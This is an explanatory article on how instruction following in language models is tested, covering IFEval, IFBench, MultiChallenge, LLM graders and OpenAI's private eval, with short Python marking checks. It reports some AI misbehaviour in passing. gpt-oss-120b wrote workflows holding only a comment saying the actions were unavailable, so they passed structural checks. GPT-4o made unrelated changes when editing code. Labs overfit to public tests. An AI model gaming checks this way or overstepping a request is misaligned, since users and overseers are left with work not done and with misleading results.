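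Newer models have the same trouble with keys. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) asked five models to extract sample sizes, variables and statistical results from 52 scientific articles and return them as lists in JSON. They counted an output as broken if it was not a well-formed, non-empty list under the key named in the prompt. When the models processed one article at a time and then combined the results, 65% of outputs were broken for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, 42% for the 122-billion-parameter version and 5% for GPT-5.4. Gemma 4 had no broken outputs, although at 31 billion parameters it is about a quarter of the size of the larger Qwen model.

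All 162 of the larger Qwen's broken outputs used the wrong key, such as "result" or "data" instead of the "answers" the prompt asked for. Constrained decoding would have prevented them all, but Tan and colleagues did not use it and mention it only as future work. It would have helped less in the runs where the models read all the articles of a field at once. Error rates in those runs were lower (17% for the small Qwen and 10% for the large one), and nearly all the errors were empty lists under the correct key, which are valid JSON. A stricter schema could forbid empty lists, but the model would then have to write an entry even if it had found nothing.

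Tan and colleagues repaired the broken outputs before scoring the content, and the content was still poor. On questions that required an exact final result about variables and methods, such as how many different statistical methods the articles used, the models were right 2.3% of the time. Valid syntax does not guarantee correct content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models, calls a wrong answer in the correct format "wrong answer, valid schema". This case is dangerous because the software accepts the reply and carries on.

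In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues at IBM tested a working product that turns a plain-language request into an automated IT workflow, stored as a long JSON file. In the first version, the model wrote the whole file at once. In the second, it wrote the variables, then the main steps, then the steps nested inside loops and conditions. In both versions, a program checked the file and sent any errors back to the model, which wrote a small patch instead of starting again. Six models each attempted 29 real requests eight times per version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged a sample of the valid workflows against the original requests.

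| Model | Valid workflows, written at once | Valid workflows, written in parts | Requests satisfied, written in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 H Small | 31.5% | 84.1% | 17.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 33.2% | 95.7% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Medium | 39.2% | 96.1% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 74.1% | 34.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.8% | 90.5% | 55.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.8% | 97.8% | 6.9% |

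Every model's output was more valid when the task was split, but the split may not account for all of the improvement, because the second version also gave the models more reference material and a plan drawn up earlier. The judge was also a language model, and Wrenn and colleagues have not yet compared its judgments with those of human experts. Even so, the gap between the last two columns is too wide to be due to the judge's errors alone.

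gpt-oss-120b produced the most valid files but satisfied the fewest requests. It often wrote a workflow containing only a single comment that the necessary actions were unavailable. Comments are allowed in workflows, so these files passed every structural check. If an administrator had asked for a workflow to close an exposed network port, such a file would have left the port open.

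## Public tests marked by programs and by other models, 2023 to 2025

Programs mark most of the well-known public tests of instruction following. This makes the tests inexpensive to run, but a program can mark a useless reply as correct, as IBM's checker did with the empty workflows. The most widely used test is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google published in November 2023. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a reply entirely in one language or a ban on commas.

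### One IFEval prompt and its checks

Zhou and colleagues began with plain requests such as "write an essay" and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed. They then had it reword the remaining prompts, because a tested model might otherwise do well by recognising one phrasing of a constraint. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

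Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a ready-to-run version of the test, includes a typical example. The prompt asks for a summary of at least 300 words of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. Simplified versions of the three checks fit in a few lines of Python:

```python
import re

def no_commas(reply):
    return "," not in reply

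def enough_words(reply):
    return len(reply.split()) >= 300

def enough_highlights(reply):
    return len(re.findall(r"\*[^*\n]+\*", reply)) >= 3
```

The last check looks for text between asterisks, which is how Markdown, a simple formatting language, marks emphasis.

IFEval has two ways of applying such checks. Strict marking tests the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose marking tests eight versions of it: the original, the reply without its first line, without its last line and without both, and then the same four with all asterisks removed. The marking script that Google Research (2024) released does roughly this:

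```python
def loosely_follows(check, reply):
    lines = reply.split("\n")
    cuts = [lines, lines[1:], lines[:-1], lines[1:-1]]
    texts = ["\n".join(c).strip() for c in cuts]
    texts += [t.replace("*", "") for t in texts]
    return any(t and check(t) for t in texts)
```

The constraint passes if any of the eight versions meets it. An empty version never counts, because it would otherwise satisfy the ban on commas.

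Suppose the model's reply opens with the line "Sure, here is the summary:" and continues with 297 words that contain three highlighted titles and no commas. Under strict marking, the comma in the first line breaks the ban on commas, so the reply meets two of the three constraints and fails the prompt. Under loose marking, the script deletes the first line and the ban is satisfied. Without that line, the reply is three words short, but the script checks each constraint separately, and the full reply has enough words at 302. The reply therefore passes on all three constraints, although no single version of it meets them all.

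Zhou and colleagues introduced loose marking because strict marking fails some replies unfairly, such as when a model puts a required closing phrase in bold. They acknowledge that loose marking also passes some bad replies, and they treat it as a supplement to the strict score. Loose marking would be the wrong measure for the kettle shop, because it deletes the greeting that stops the website from reading the JSON.

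On IFEval, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts under strict marking and 79.3% under loose marking. It met 83.6% of individual constraints under strict marking and 85.4% under loose marking. PaLM 2 S, a much smaller Google model, met every constraint on 43.1% of prompts under strict marking. Inspect Evals averages the four measures into one score, which for GPT-4 would be 81.3%. The same replies can score 77% or 85% depending on the measure, so two published IFEval scores are comparable only if they use the same one.

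### What the program ignores

One IFEval prompt is a request for a funny haiku about moms that contains the words "mom" and "mother". The program checks for the two words but not for syllable count or humour, so an unfunny sentence of prose containing both words would pass. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out subjective judgements because people disagree about what is funny and how much explanation is too much.

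The 25 types also cover OpenAI's six classes unevenly. Many concern format, several require particular content, and a few are prohibitions. Only one sets an order of steps, by requiring the model to repeat the request before answering it. None requires the model to sort a list or admit that information is missing, so a model that sorts lists wrongly and invents missing facts could still score 100% on IFEval.

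### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes making training data by combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A lab can raise its score this way without training on any test prompts, because the model becomes familiar with IFEval's 25 types of constraint.

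Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built IFBench to test how well models follow constraints they were not trained on. It has 58 new types of constraint in seven categories, including counting, ratios, sentence structure and copying from the prompt. Some came from language model users, who described constraints they had tried, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills. They added the constraints to real user requests that had been left out of the public release of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. People then checked that each constraint suited its request. The final test has 300 prompts.

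The constraints are demanding, and one requires two statements for every question in the reply. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, a page of sample prompts and replies, shows a multiple-choice question about night-time air in the countryside that also requires ten single-word palindromes of at least five letters. The model offered "Able", "A rotor" and "A Toyota, a Taco". Another prompt requires the word "labyrinth" five times. The model used it thirteen times, including ten in five consecutive repetitions of "labyrinth within labyrinth".

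Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from Ai2, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7% and 31.3%, and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 scored 61.7% and 16.7%. OpenAI had reported 87.4% on IFEval for GPT-4.1, but the model scored below 50% on IFBench, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints, and people would also find it harder to write ten palindromes than to keep to a word limit. One of their training experiments is better evidence because it changed only the numbers in the constraints, not the types. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences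 and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training covered the tested range.

IFBench scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, currently ranks Grok 4.3 first in its *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The test has 300 prompts, so the gap is about one prompt.

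Ai2 (2026) listed more scores in May. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1%, but the leading Claude models scored only 54.3% to 58.6%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following overlaps little with the skills most labs concentrate on, such as coding, so work on those skills rarely improves it. That would explain why scores cluster by company, but a high score may then mainly reflect a lab's choice to train for this kind of constraint.

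IFBench's constraints and checking code have been public since 2025, so labs can now practise on its 58 types of constraint as they did on IFEval's 25, which is the problem IFBench was meant to reveal. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) responded to this risk by giving more weight in its overall index to tests whose contents are not public, "to prevent gaming".

### Twenty prompts and 256 models

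A researcher can also avoid familiar test material by writing a few new prompts and running them quickly on many models. Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) did this on 14 October 2025 for *When Models Can't Follow*. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, listed 331 models that day, and 256 of them passed a first check by naming the capital of France. Those 256 models then answered each of 20 prompts once, and a program compared each reply to an expected output.

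The models passed 43.7% of the tests overall. Their pass rate was 66.9% for constraint compliance, 57.8% for format conversion, 45.5% for data processing, 44.9% for mathematics and 12.0% for string manipulation. One model, a reasoning version of Qwen Plus, passed all 20 tests, and ten models passed none.

In the hardest test, the model had to take the text "ARTIFIC4AL INTE11IGENCE", remove the vowels and the space, reverse the rest, insert a hyphen after every three characters and convert the result to lower case. Only 2.7% of models produced "cng-11t-nl4-cft-r". Models read text as tokens, which often cover several letters at once, so they have difficulty working with individual letters. Many of these failures probably reflect a lack of ability rather than disobedience, as when an assistant cannot compare two prices.

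The other category scores should be read with more caution because 12 of the 20 prompts contain the expected output. Young and colleagues describe one test as requiring "numerical identification" of a prime, but the prompt is just "Output exactly: '10007'". They present another as a test of avoiding a common letter, but the prompt gives the model a sentence without the letter e to copy. A third of the models still failed to output 10007. Some may have included the quotation marks, since the prompt doesn't make clear whether they are part of the output, and the 10-second time limit may have cut off slower models. The 12.0% score for string manipulation is more trustworthy because no prompt in that category contains its answer.

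The test has only 20 prompts, so each is worth five percentage points. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b appears twice in the ranking, scoring 85% through OpenRouter's free version and 75% through the ordinary one. The paper also gives two pass rates for the same JSON test, 5.5% and 14.8%. Quick tests like this one can reveal a gross weakness but can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

### Composed constraints and longer conversations

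IFEval's prompts are single messages, but a customer of the kettle shop may write several, and the shop's rules apply to every reply. Multi-IF extends IFEval to conversations of several turns and to languages other than English. COLLIE makes the task harder in a different way, by combining simple constraints into compound ones. For example, it may fix both the length of a sentence and the words at certain positions in it.

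The third, MultiChallenge, comes from the data company Scale AI. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, assembled 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a message that the model must answer. The conversations test four abilities:

- Keeping an instruction. A user planning a children's film festival forbids any film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films without repeating the rule.
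- Using earlier information. A user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and several messages later asks for dessert recipes.
- Editing the right version. A user changes a schedule several times and then refers back to the plan as it stood before one particular change.
- Staying consistent. The model has explained that an e-reader needs registering once it is on wifi, and the user then suggests that choosing a book is the only step left.

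In its April 2025 announcement of GPT-4.1, OpenAI published scores on all these tests for eight of its models. MultiChallenge appears twice in the table below because OpenAI marked the replies with two graders.

| Model | IFEval | COLLIE | Multi-IF | MultiChallenge (GPT-4o as grader) | MultiChallenge (o3-mini as grader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 38.3% | 46.2% |
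| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.1% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 35.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.5% | 42.5% | 57.2% | 15.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 81.0% | 50.2% | 60.9% | 27.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 52.7% | 57.9% | 20.3% | 25.6% |
| o1 | 92.2% | 95.3% | 77.9% | 44.9% | 52.9% |
| o3-mini | 93.9% | 98.7% | 79.5% | 39.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 88.2% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 43.8% | 50.1% |

The two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, got nearly perfect scores on COLLIE, probably because they can draft a sentence, count its words and correct it before replying. This checking helps much less on MultiChallenge, where o3-mini beat GPT-4.1 by only 1.6 points with the default grader. A model cannot check its reply against the nut allergy unless it identifies the allergy as relevant. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no trend in scores as conversations grew longer.

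Low scores on MultiChallenge partly reflect how the researchers chose the conversations. They kept only those in which at least three of six leading models failed, and they acknowledge that this biases the test against those six. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was one of the six and scored about 13%. The November version was not, and it scored 27.8% in OpenAI's run with the same grader. Some of that difference may be real improvement, but choosing conversations partly by a model's failures is likely to lower its score relative to a similar model outside the six.

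### When the grader is another model

A short program cannot tell whether a dessert recipe contains nuts, because it would need to recognise that marzipan, praline and frangipane contain them. Human graders can, but MultiChallenge uses a language model to grade responses, which saves time and money.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues at first gave a model the whole conversation and a description of success and failure, but its verdicts matched those of human raters only 36% of the time. The raters had failed about 77% of the replies, so a grader that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The model must have passed more than half of the replies that the raters failed. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that models which fail most of these conversations can't be trusted to judge other models on them.

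Sirdeshmukh and colleagues instead had a person write one yes-or-no question for each conversation, which a grader could answer from the final reply alone. For the nut allergy, the question is whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts. The person has already worked out what matters in the conversation, so the grader only has to read the recipes. Agreement with human raters rose to about 94%. The drawback is that the grader's ability limits how difficult the test can be, and they held back conversations whose questions were still too hard for models to answer.

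OpenAI found that the default grader, GPT-4o, often marked replies wrongly. Replacing it with o3-mini raised GPT-4.1's score from 38.3% to 46.2%. Each of the eight models in the table gained between 5 and 16 points. OpenAI had advertised a 10.5-point lead for GPT-4.1 over GPT-4o, but with o3-mini as the grader the lead was 6.3 points. GPT-4.1 nano also moved ahead of GPT-4o mini.

These changes are hard to reconcile with 94% agreement. If the default grader had been wrong about only 6% of a model's replies, correcting it could have moved that model's score by at most six points, yet GPT-4.1 nano's score rose by 16. GPT-4o may have judged the newer models' replies less accurately than the replies Sirdeshmukh and colleagues checked against human verdicts, or o3-mini may be too lenient. OpenAI's evidence that o3-mini grades better comes from samples its staff inspected, and the company did not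 publish how often o3-mini agrees with people.

A developer who uses a model as a grader should therefore have people mark a sample of the same replies, and repeat the comparison after changing either the grader or the model under test. The developer should look at bad replies the grader passed separately from good replies it failed, because the first kind of error hides failures and the second leads the developer to fix rules that already work.

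### The dispute over artificial constraints

Surge AI (2025), a company that sells human-written data to AI labs, criticises IFEval, arguing that the instructions people really give and the instructions a program can verify "have almost no overlap". It cites an IFEval task that asks for a research proposal on how language changes, with no commas and no letter "c", which rules out words such as "communication", "lexical" and "discourse". A model could fill the proposal with nonsense and still pass. Surge has a commercial interest in the argument, because it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, a rival test in which experts write both the prompts and the marking criteria.

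Pyatkin and colleagues accept part of this criticism, conceding that IFBench's constraints can seem contrived and that a program can't easily verify many of the constraints people use. But Surge overstates its case, because developers do ask for JSON, word limits, fixed phrases and forbidden words, all of which a program can check. Surge's own example of a realistic system prompt, for a fitness coach, allows at most two emojis in a reply and bans exclamation points and Markdown. Code could check those three rules more cheaply and consistently than a model could. The same coach also has to plan exercise for a user who mentioned a torn knee ligament one message earlier, and a program can't check whether the plan suits that injury.

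Even when a program can check a constraint, it may mark a reply wrongly. Stanford AIMS Lab shows a reply to an IFBench prompt that was marked correct although its quotations are nested only two levels deep and the prompt requires at least three. The program probably mistook the apostrophe in "one's" for a quotation mark. An engineer can find an error like that by reading the code, fix it once and re-mark every stored reply. When a model does the marking, errors are harder to find because they can depend on how a reply is worded.

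AdvancedIF replaces the program with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a language model applies to each reply. This covers far more of what developers ask for, but the marking is less accurate. Surge reports that a grader trained on thousands of expert judgements reached an F1 score of 0.728 against human verdicts. F1 combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect grader would score 1. Surge says this is 41% better than prompting a model to grade without that training, which puts the prompted model at about 0.52.

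## Developers' complaints become six classes and a private eval, 2025

Public tests of instruction following contain the instructions researchers thought to include, and a program can grade most of them. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI built a private eval from developers' requests and complaints. The company published scores in April 2025 but not the prompts, so other labs can't train on them and outsiders can't inspect them. Michelle Pokrass, who led a post-training team at OpenAI that worked on the model, described the process in two podcast interviews that spring.

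### How a vague complaint became a test

Customers rarely told OpenAI exactly what was wrong. In May 2025, Pokrass told the investment firm Redpoint that a user might describe a model only as "kind of weird in this one use case", according to Tubegraph, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of videos. OpenAI's staff then had to talk to the user and write their own prompts until they found a fault they could test for.

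Suppose the kettle shop's developer reports that the assistant is "a bit odd about returns". An engineer might play a customer with a cracked kettle in fifty conversations and find that in six of them the model asks for the email address before the order number. The engineer then knows which rule the model breaks and how often, and can repeat the same fifty conversations with the next model.

One conversation with a user showed that models were not good enough at ignoring their general knowledge and answering only from the text supplied. Tubegraph reports that standard benchmarks would not normally catch this. A model might remember from a web page that one of the shop's kettles draws 2,200 watts. Even if the figure is right, the shop wants the model to answer "I don't have that information", because the manufacturer may have changed the kettle since the page went up.

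OpenAI chose which faults to pursue by looking for recurring themes in customers' feedback, and added problems its own staff had met when using the models or building on them. This method favours common faults, so OpenAI would probably take a long time to write an eval for a failure that ruins one company's product but affects nobody else.

To find more examples of a fault, OpenAI searched the API traffic that developers had agreed to share. Pokrass described the process in Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025), an interview recorded on launch day. OpenAI first removes identifying details, and its models then sort the prompts into categories. If developers complain about ordered instructions, the team can search the data for good examples and work out how to grade them. She contrasted these prompts with public tests, which use instructions such as writing exactly four words because code can check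 them. In real traffic, she said, "many of the really interesting instructions are actually challenging to grade".

The sorting can introduce its own bias. A language model will easily classify "First ask for the order number, then the email address" as an ordered instruction. But the same rule worded as "Never ask for an email address until you have the order number" looks like a prohibition, and if the sorting model classifies it as one, the examples of ordered instructions will include too few rules worded that way.

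According to Tubegraph, the team spent about three months on evals, three months on training experiments and one month on alpha testing, when early users tried new versions and OpenAI retrained the model in response. OpenAI also released early versions through OpenRouter under the code names Quasar Alpha and Optimus to get feedback from developers. The instruction-following eval was the team's "north star" during development.

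OpenAI both wrote that eval and developed GPT-4.1, so the model's score on it is not an independent result. A team that runs many experiments and keeps the changes that raise one score tends to end up with a model suited to that test, even if the team never trains on the prompts. When Latent Space asked about COLLIE, the public test of compound constraints, Pokrass replied that eval authors and model developers had better not collaborate too much, so that nobody tries to game the test.

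The evals also didn't cover everything. One alpha user preferred an earlier version of GPT-4.1 to the one OpenAI shipped, even though the shipped version scored higher on every eval.

### The six classes and their boundaries

OpenAI says its categories came from developers' feedback about which parts of instruction following mattered most to them. It gave a short definition and at least one example for each category.

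| Class | What the instruction requires | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Format following | A custom format for the reply | XML, YAML or Markdown |
| Negative instructions | Avoiding a certain behaviour | "Don't ask the user to contact support" |
| Ordered instructions | Carrying out several instructions in a given order | "First ask for the user's name, then ask for their email" |
| Content requirements | Including certain information | "Always include amount of protein when writing a nutrition plan" |
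| Ranking | Putting the output in a particular order | "Sort the response by population count" |
| Overconfidence | Saying "I don't know" or similar if the information is unavailable or the request falls outside a given category | "If you do not know the answer, provide the support contact email" |

Ordered instructions are easy to confuse with ranking instructions. An ordered instruction specifies the order of the model's actions, often over several messages, while a ranking instruction specifies how to arrange items within a reply. A grader can mark the shop's kettle list from the reply and the catalogue alone, but it needs the conversation to tell whether the model asked for the email address too early.

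Overconfidence is the only class that OpenAI named after the failure instead of the instruction, and the name fits only half of the definition. The definition covers a model that invents a wattage, which is overconfident, but it also covers a model that answers a question it was told to turn away. If the shop's system prompt told the model to turn away questions unrelated to kitchen appliances, and a customer asked for the capital of Peru, the model would break the rule by answering "Lima", even though it would be right to be confident in that answer.

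A single instruction can also belong to more than one class. "Never recommend a product without giving its price" is worded as a prohibition but acts as a content requirement. OpenAI doesn't explain how it classified such cases.

The list is also incomplete. OpenAI calls it "several key categories" and says the eval also covers verbosity and length, which have no class of their own. There is also no class for doing more than the user asked, although OpenAI measured one form of this separately. When editing code, GPT-4o made unrelated changes 9% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. According to Tubegraph, Pokrass called instruction following one of the hardest things to define in machine learning, because it means hundreds of different things to different people. The six classes are best read as what OpenAI's customers cared about at the time, and another lab's customers might have produced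 a different list.

### Scores on the hard prompts

OpenAI divided each class into easy, medium and hard prompts, without explaining how it judged difficulty. It published only one score per model, covering the hard prompts from all classes combined. It said that GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o "on hard prompts in particular", so a developer with simple prompts will probably see a smaller improvement than these scores suggest.

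The table combines the April results with those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) and adds each model's COLLIE score for comparison. Reasoning models write out hidden working before they reply, and OpenAI ran them at high effort.

| Model | Reasoning model | Internal eval, hard prompts | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 27.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | No | 29.2% | 50.2% |
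| GPT-4.1 nano | No | 31.6% | 42.5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 44.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 45.1% | 54.6% |
| o3 | Yes | 47.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 49.1% | 65.8% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 50.0% | 98.7% |
| o1 | Yes | 51.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 54.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 64.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 65.8% | 98.5% |

GPT-4.1 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o, but it still failed about half of the test. GPT-4.5 scored highest of the models available in April. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at a much lower cost. Pokrass told Latent Space that her team had carried some of GPT-4.5's strength in instruction following over to GPT-4.1.

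Some of GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o may come from the choice of prompts. Developers could complain only about the models they were using, which in late 2024 often meant GPT-4o. A test built from those complaints would contain many prompts on which GPT-4o was known to fail, and a later model could score higher on them without being much better overall. MultiChallenge has the same problem with the six models used to select its conversations.

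OpenAI also does not say whether the 49.1% is a share of single constraints or of whole prompts. If it is a share of whole prompts, and if each prompt had six constraints and failures were independent, GPT-4.1 would have met about 89% of single constraints (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.49) and GPT-4o about 81%. If it is a share of single constraints, GPT-4.1 broke about half of them. A developer could build a product, with some extra checks, on a model that meets 89% of constraints, but hardly on one that meets half.

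Pokrass told Redpoint that "the shelf life of an eval is like three months", because models improve and soon reach the top of the scale. Even GPT-5 nano, for example, scores 97% on COLLIE. The internal eval lasted longer. By her timetable, the main work on evals ended around December 2024, and eight months later the best model still failed about a third of the hard prompts.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI has reported this score for any model since GPT-5. LLM Stats' *Internal API instruction following (hard)*, a leaderboard last updated in June 2026, lists no later models. But it also omits o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, so it could have missed later scores too. It ranks GPT-5 first with 64.0%, although OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-5 mini 65.8%.

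### Why o3-mini's lead on COLLIE disappears

o3-mini beats GPT-4.5 by 26 points on the public COLLIE benchmark but trails it by four on OpenAI's hard prompts. A developer who relied only on the public score to choose between them would have expected o3-mini to follow instructions far better, and would probably have been disappointed.

The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different skills. Reasoning models probably do well on COLLIE because they can count words and revise before replying, but counting doesn't help with "Don't ask the user to contact support". The model has to recognise that "our team would love to hear from you" breaks the rule, and if it didn't notice this while drafting, rereading the draft may not help. Pokrass's remark that the interesting instructions are hard to grade supports this explanation, because a model often can't mechanically check an instruction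 that a program can't grade.

o3 also leads GPT-4.1 on COLLIE, by 33 points, but trails it by two points on the hard prompts. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini are 42 points apart on COLLIE and almost level on the internal eval. The COLLIE scores of the seven reasoning models in the table span less than four points, while their internal scores span 21. Once a model can count and revise, its COLLIE score gives almost no indication of how well it handles developers' requests.

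GPT-4.5's size may also have helped it. Pokrass described GPT-4.1 as much smaller than GPT-4.5, and a large model might be better at working out what a loosely worded system prompt means. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, scored two points higher than GPT-4.5, so a model does not have to be large to do well. The GPT-5 models also show that reasoning does not in itself lower scores on the hard prompts. They probably did better than o3 partly because of what OpenAI trained them for, and by then OpenAI had this eval to guide its training.

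The four-point gap could also be chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of hard prompts. If each score is the share of prompts passed and the two models' results are independent, a gap of this size would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only with about 1,200 prompts or more. Fewer would be needed if both models tended to fail the same prompts. The gap could also depend on the grader. Replacing the grader on MultiChallenge changed the scores of OpenAI's models by 5 to 16 points, and OpenAI has not described how it grades the internal eval. It is therefore uncertain whether o3-mini was really worse than GPT-4.5, but neither chance nor a moderately inaccurate grader could easily explain the loss of a 26-point lead.

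### A more literal model

Early testers noticed that GPT-4.1 could be more literal than its predecessors, and OpenAI advised developers to write explicit and specific prompts. The change helps developers who write exactly the rules they intend. But a prompt may have worked on an older model because the model inferred exceptions the developer never wrote down.

The shop's fourth rule requires any reply about a return to state the 30-day deadline. When a customer asks whether her returned kettle has reached the warehouse, an older model might omit the deadline because she has plainly met it. A more literal model tells her that she has 30 days to return the kettle, even though she has already sent it. A grader would mark this reply as correct, but the customer would wonder whether anyone had read her message. The developer should limit the rule to customers who have not yet posted the item.

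Pokrass told Latent Space that stating an instruction once and clearly should be enough, and that capital letters and offers of tips are unnecessary, though she did not rule them out. Her colleague Josh McGrath made an exception for prompts that contain a lot of text. The team had tried putting the instructions before the text, after it and in both places, and found that repeating them worked best.

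### What the alpha partners measured

OpenAI also published results from companies that had tried GPT-4.1 before its release on their own private tests.

| Partner | Private test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, a coding tool | Internal coding benchmark | 60% higher than GPT-4o |
| Qodo, a code-review tool | Reviews of 200 proposed code changes | Better suggestion than other leading models in 55% of cases |
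| Blue J, a tax-research service | Its hardest tax scenarios | 53% more accurate than GPT-4o |
| Hex, a data-analysis tool | Its hardest database queries | Nearly twice as good |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal review of several documents at once | Accuracy 17% higher than with GPT-4o |
| Carlyle, an investment firm | Finding data in very large documents | 50% better |

Most of these figures are relative and given without a baseline. "53% more accurate" could mean a rise from 30% to 46%, which would leave Blue J with a model that gets most of its hard cases wrong, or from 60% to 92%, which might be good enough to sell. Qodo gives more detail, which weakens its result. If each of the 200 cases was a comparison with one rival, 55% means 110 wins to 90. If the two models were equally good, the chance of a particular one winning at least 110 cases would be about one in ten.

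OpenAI listed only Blue J and Hex under instruction following, and neither company's test isolates that ability. Hex found that GPT-4.1 was more reliable at choosing the right tables from a large, ambiguous database. A model can choose the wrong table because it misunderstands the data, just as the shop's assistant can put kettles in the wrong order because it can't compare prices.

A further problem is that OpenAI chose which partners' results to put on its launch page, and it was unlikely to choose a company whose private test had shown no improvement. Some partners also had a commercial interest in the launch, such as Windsurf, which was offering GPT-4.1 free to its users for a limited time. OpenAI later wrote, without giving scores, that GPT-5 had set records on many testers' private evals. The agent company Manus, also without giving a score, called GPT-5's performance the best it had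 ever seen from a single model on its internal benchmarks.

Windsurf's figure is somewhat more informative than the rest, because the company says its benchmark correlates strongly with how often users accept a code change on first review. A private test is most useful to the company that owns it, which knows what the questions are and how much a wrong answer matters. Blue J learned from its test whether to switch models, but another tax firm can learn very little from the percentage. Pokrass thought such tests were underrated. According to Tubegraph's summary of her advice, the most successful startups have evals good enough to try out each new model as soon as it appears.

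### The case for and against a private eval

Keeping OpenAI's prompts secret makes the test useful for longer, because other labs can't train models on them as they can on IFBench's constraints. Real prompts are also hard to publish, because developers' system prompts may reveal how their products work even after names are removed.

But the eval is private only from outsiders. The people who train OpenAI's models can consult it whenever they like, and they used it to guide the development of GPT-4.1. Secrecy keeps competitors from tailoring their models to the test, but it doesn't keep OpenAI from doing so, and OpenAI has reported results only for its own models.

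A single score for the hard tier also does little to help developers choose a model. If the six classes count equally, GPT-4.1's 20-point gain over GPT-4o could come from 40-point gains in three classes and none in the other three. The kettle shop, whose customers overpay because lists are badly sorted, would want to know whether ranking was one of the three that improved. OpenAI could publish scores by class without revealing the prompts.

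Outsiders also can't check the grading, though they can with a public test such as IFBench. They can't tell whether OpenAI's grader counts a polite hint about the support team as a violation, or whether some of the hard prompts contain contradictory instructions.

A company that keeps a test to itself can publish only the flattering scores. The published results don't suggest that OpenAI did this in 2025. It published one table in which its new GPT-4.1 scored lower than three of its older models, and another in which o3 scored lower than GPT-4.1. But OpenAI could stop publishing scores at any time without explanation, and readers couldn't tell whether it had abandoned the test or was withholding a bad score.

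OpenAI could have answered some of these objections by releasing old prompts. If an eval lasts about three months, its prompts soon lose their value to the lab, but outsiders could still use them to judge the test's quality. When it launched GPT-4.1, the company published two new tests of how models handle very long inputs, OpenAI-MRCR and Graphwalks. It had generated both artificially, so they contained no customer data. To release prompts from the instruction-following eval, it would have had to rewrite them or get the developers' permission.

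### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

An outside organisation can write a private eval, but it has to run the eval on a lab's model. If it sends the prompts through the lab's API, the lab receives the test. If the lab instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the lab risks losing its most valuable property. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and on labs' promises not to record the prompts.

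In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical alternative. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as a cryptographic "box". The box is an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The model receives the prompts only inside it, and both sides can verify cryptographically that the enclave is keeping their material private.

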